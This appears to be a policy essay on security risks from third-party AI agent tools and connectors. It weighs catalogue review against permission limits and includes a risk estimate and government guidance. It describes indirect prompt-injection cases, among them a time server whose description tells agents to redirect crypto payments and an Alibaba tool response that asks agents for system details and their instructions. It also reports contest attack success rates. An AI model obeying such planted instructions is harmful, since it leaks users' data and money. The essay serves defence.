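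An agent may also find and install tools itself, so no person has a chance to hesitate. Taking the person out of the decision could help defenders, though, because the scammers in Singapore succeeded by persuading people to bypass their phones' protections. If the software around the model blocks every tool that isn't on an approved list, an attacker who manipulates the model still can't get it to install anything else. The software has to enforce this rule, because an attacker could manipulate the model into ignoring a rule that exists only in its instructions.

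The last difference is that one tool can misuse access the user granted to another. *AgentBound* (Bühler, Biagiola and colleagues, 2026) tested a server that tells the time. Its description included an instruction to redirect cryptocurrency payments whenever the agent used a separate wallet tool. The time server had no access to the wallet and didn't need any. Security specialists call this a "confused deputy" attack, in which someone with few permissions gets a trusted program to use its broader permissions for them.

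Reviewing tools one at a time can therefore miss a dangerous combination. Twenty tools form 190 pairs, and a directory's reviewers don't know which 20 an organisation will choose.

### Indirect prompt injection through an approved tool

In early December 2026, a developer reported that ordinary queries made through Alibaba Cloud's official command-line tool had returned instructions addressed to his AI agent. According to The Hacker News' *Alibaba Cloud Got Caught Prompt-Injecting AI Agents* (2026), the instructions were to send back the computer's login name and internet address, the location of the project's code, and the agent's own task and instructions, none of which the queries needed.

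The developer suspected tampering, but the responses came over a connection with a valid certificate for Alibaba's domain. Alibaba then confirmed that it had sent them to counter suspected automated abuse, and said it would stop returning such prompts. The developer supplied nothing, and there is no evidence that any agent complied.

The tool wasn't listed in an agent directory, but a reviewer would have found a genuine client from a well-known company, and the text appeared only after about an hour of normal use. Alibaba's case is unusual because the instructions came from the service itself. An attacker would more often put them in an email or a document and wait for a legitimate tool to fetch it. Underhill (2026), in *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks*, reports that criminals are developing software for this purpose.

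Success rates depend heavily on the model and on how hard the attacker tries. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a public contest in which 464 people made about 272,000 attempts on 13 models. To succeed, an attack generally had to make the agent do something harmful and keep any sign of it out of the agent's reply. About 3.2% of attempts succeeded, with rates by model ranging from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Contestants could read the agent's conversation beforehand and knew exactly which action they had to cause. Real attackers seldom know that much, and the researchers treat their results as an upper bound for attacks of this kind, not as a real-world frequency.

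The contest's organiser, Gray Swan, later ran 1,804 of the best attacks against newer models. Anthropic published the results in September 2026. An attacker with 15 attempts had a 1.0% chance of success against Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, compared with 9.2% for the strongest model from another company and 24% to 53% for most of the rest. In the scenarios that involved calling tools rather than writing code or operating a screen, Fable 5.1's rate was 0.0%. Anthropic has an interest in this comparison, although an outside company did the testing.

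A more persistent attacker did much better. Gray Swan also has attack software that had been refined on 40 coding scenarios against earlier Claude models. With 200 attempts at each scenario, it succeeded against Fable 5.1 at least once in 31 of the 40. When Anthropic added a detector that inspects content before the model acts on it, the number fell to 18. Claude Opus 5 did better than Fable 5.1 on this test but worse on the fixed set of attacks, so a model's ranking depends on the test. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 had low failure rates against attacks typed directly into the chat and higher ones against attacks that arrived through tools.

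### An estimate for an organisation with 20 tools

A rough calculation can show how much these later routes matter. Suppose an organisation chooses 20 agent tools and uses them for a year. Three of the inputs below come from studies, and the rest are guesses.

| Route | Assumption | Expected compromises without review | Share that review prevents (guess) | Expected compromises with review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
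| New malicious listing | 0.3% of chosen tools are malicious (ESET's rate for skills) | 0.060 | 80% | 0.012 |
| Impersonation | 0.1% of chosen tools are fakes (guess) | 0.020 | 80% | 0.004 |
| Publisher takeover | 0.1% of tools a year (guess) | 0.020 | 10% | 0.018 |
| Post-approval change | 0.1% of tools a year turn harmful (guess) | 0.020 | 10% | 0.018 |
| Vulnerable item | 2.7% have an exploitable flaw (Li and Gao); attackers use 5% of these (guess) | 0.027 | 20% | 0.022 |
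| Harmful content | Agents read 10 hidden instructions a year (guess); 0.5% succeed (lowest rate in the contest) | 0.050 | 0% | 0.050 |
| **Total** | | **0.197** | **37%** | **0.124** |

Under these assumptions, the organisation would expect a compromise about once in five years without review and once in eight years with it. That reduction is worthwhile, but well below the 80% that review achieves against the first two routes.

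The overall benefit depends on what share of the original risk, *s*, comes from the last four routes. Review prevents about 8% of that part, so:

$$\text{reduction} = 0.80 \times (1 - s) + 0.08 \times s$$

| Share of risk from the last four routes | Reduction from review |
|---|---|
| 20% | 66% |
| 40% | 51% |
| 60% (close to the estimate above) | 37% |
| 80% | 22% |
| 95% | 12% |

The number of hidden instructions agents read is the weakest input, because nobody has published a count for ordinary organisations. If agents read 100 a year instead of 10, review would prevent only 11% of all compromises. It would still prevent the same 0.073 compromises, so the lower percentage is no reason to drop review.

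The choice of model could matter more than the choice of catalogue. Replacing the most resistant model in the contest with the least resistant would add 0.8 expected compromises a year, about eleven times the number that review prevents. The real difference is probably smaller, since few attackers can tailor their instructions as closely as the contestants did.

The vulnerability figure is also uncertain. Bühler and colleagues cite a study of 1,899 MCP servers that found security vulnerabilities in about 7% of them. Using that figure would raise the row from 0.027 to 0.070.

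### Limits on what a tool may do

Review tries to keep bad tools out, whereas permission limits reduce the harm a tool can do once it is in. AgentBound, the system that Bühler and colleagues built, applies limits to MCP servers in a way that resembles Android's permissions:

1. Each server comes with a manifest that lists the kinds of access it needs, such as reading files or using the network.
2. When the agent starts the server, the user approves specific folders and web addresses.
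3. A component called AgentBox runs the server in an isolated container and blocks everything else.

A maps server could then contact Google's map service but not an attacker's machine. The researchers tried AgentBox on 14 malicious or deliberately vulnerable servers from two public collections. By their account of each test, it stopped the attacks for eight servers and failed for five. The last server combined several attacks, and AgentBox stopped some but not others. The researchers count nine prevented attacks in total. The servers were not chosen as a representative sample, so eight out of 14 isn't a success rate for real attacks.

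Limiting a tool's permissions works well only when an attack needs access that the tool's job doesn't require. AgentBox couldn't stop the time server from redirecting payments, because the payment tool was contacting an address it had permission to use. It would probably have failed against postmark-mcp for the same reason, since the stolen copies were sent as ordinary emails.

Writing manifests by hand for thousands of servers would be tedious, so the researchers had a language model write them for 296 popular ones. They sent 96 to the servers' developers and report that 80.9% were correct, but only about 21 developers gave a clear verdict. The researchers also wrote their own manifests for 48 servers, and these provide better evidence because they agreed with the model's on 96% of individual permissions. Most of the errors were missing permissions, which would stop a tool from working properly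 but wouldn't help an attacker.

The delay is negligible, at less than a millisecond per operation and a fraction of a second when a server starts. But AgentBox may leave a gap at installation, because it downloads the server's package before it restricts the network. A malicious install script might briefly be able to send out anything the user had shared with the container. AgentBox also can't contain a remote connector, whose code runs on someone else's computer, so an organisation has to limit which of the connector's tools the agent may call. PromptArmor's *The Risks of Connectors in Your AI Applications* notes that all the major AI applications give administrators some control over connectors, but some of these controls are finer than others.

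If limits prevented half of the compromises on every route in the 20-tool estimate, they would cut the total by 50%, compared with 37% for review. Using both would cut it by 69% if limits also stopped half of the compromises that review missed. By the formula above, review alone would prevent more compromises than limits alone only if the last four routes made up less than about 42% of the risk. The 50% figure is a guess, and it is probably too generous for organisations whose tools are mostly remote.

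### The costs of gatekeeping

Thorough review takes time, and agent catalogues are growing fast. PromptArmor counted 7,148 callable tools in ChatGPT's directory in early May 2026 and 20,214 at the end of June. Reviewing each additional tool for half an hour would take about 6,500 hours, which is roughly what 20 people working full time could do in those eight weeks. A large AI company could afford that, but waiting for review would delay security fixes.

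A gatekeeper can also use its position against competitors. Britain's Competition and Markets Authority designated Apple's and Google's mobile platforms as having "strategic market status" in October 2025, according to its *Improving the way Apple and Google deliver app store services* (2026). Ashfords' *Apple and Google commit to app store reforms* describes the regulator's concern that the two companies' control over distribution could disadvantage developers and restrict competition. In April 2026 the regulator accepted commitments from both. TechRepublic's *Apple and Google Agree to UK App Store Reforms After UK Pressure* reports that these include a promise to review apps in a "fair, objective and transparent" way and to give no preferential treatment.

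The makers of AI assistants could face the same temptation, because some connectors compete with features the makers sell. The danger is smaller while users can add unlisted connectors, as they can in Claude. It would grow if an assistant maker allowed only the connectors in its directory, even for good security reasons.

False confidence is harder to measure. If a badge goes only to tools with half the usual risk, but people install twice as many tools because they trust the badge, their total risk stays the same. Disclaimers may not help much, because users may see only the badge.

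Central control also changes the pattern of failures. Imagine 1,000 organisations that each run their own tools and each have a 1% chance of a serious breach in a year. About ten will have one in a typical year. If they all rely on one host with a 1% chance of a breach that hits all of them, the average is still ten a year, but all 1,000 are hit together about once in 100 years, on average, and none in the other years. The flaw in Smithery's hosting could have caused a failure of that kind.

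### Policy options and their backers

Governments have so far preferred voluntary standards for catalogues. On December 9, 2022, Britain published a code of practice setting minimum security and privacy requirements for app stores and developers, according to WSGR Data Advisor's *UK Government Publishes New Code of Practice for App Store Operators* (2022). The UK government's *Government response to the call for views on app security and privacy* (2022) describes Britain as the first country to make the case for such a baseline and reports 59 responses to the proposals. The current version of the code, the UK government's *Code of practice for app store operators and app developers (updated)* (2023), has eight principles and remains voluntary, although existing law already requires parts of it.

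The 2023 revision relaxed some of the rules. RPC's *Government makes changes to voluntary code of practice for app store operators* reports that developers gained a week to challenge the removal of an app as malicious, and that stores no longer have to remove apps that have gone two years without an update. A similar deadline for agent tools would remove abandoned listings that attackers could take over, but it would also remove many small programs that work well without updates.

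It's unclear whether the code covers agent directories. Ropes & Gray's *UK Government publishes code of practice for app store operators* (2022) quotes a definition that includes companies whose interface "enables third parties to implement additional functionality". A connector directory arguably fits those words, but the code came out nearly two years before the Model Context Protocol. Australia has written similar voluntary guidance. The Department of Home Affairs' *App Code of Practice* reports that most stakeholders in a 2025 consultation supported a voluntary code.

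Official advice on agents puts more of the work on the organisations that use them. In their joint guidance of May 2026, the Australian Signals Directorate and its partner agencies recommend a trusted registry of outside components and an approved list of tools and versions, which the organisation should check regularly. They also recommend strict limits on access and say agents should never be able to change their own privileges. They want tool descriptions in a standard format without persuasive language, which directories could enforce with little effort.

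The agencies go further and advise organisations to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. A company that followed this strictly would have little use for a connector to its email or customer records. Many companies will probably ignore this advice, so the technical limits matter more.

Other Australian bodies have made similar recommendations. In July 2026, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) again recommended validating third-party tools and keeping agents' permissions to a minimum. The Digital Transformation Agency's *Agentic AI addendum introduction* calls for tools with access controls and for checks on their inputs and outputs. Checking a tool's output is one of the few official recommendations that directly address hidden instructions, because it can be done every time an agent uses a tool, even an approved one.

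An organisation can follow the advice to approve specific versions only for servers that run on its own machines, because the developer of a remote connector decides which version is running. It can refuse remote connectors, or accept them with read-only access and monitor announced changes.
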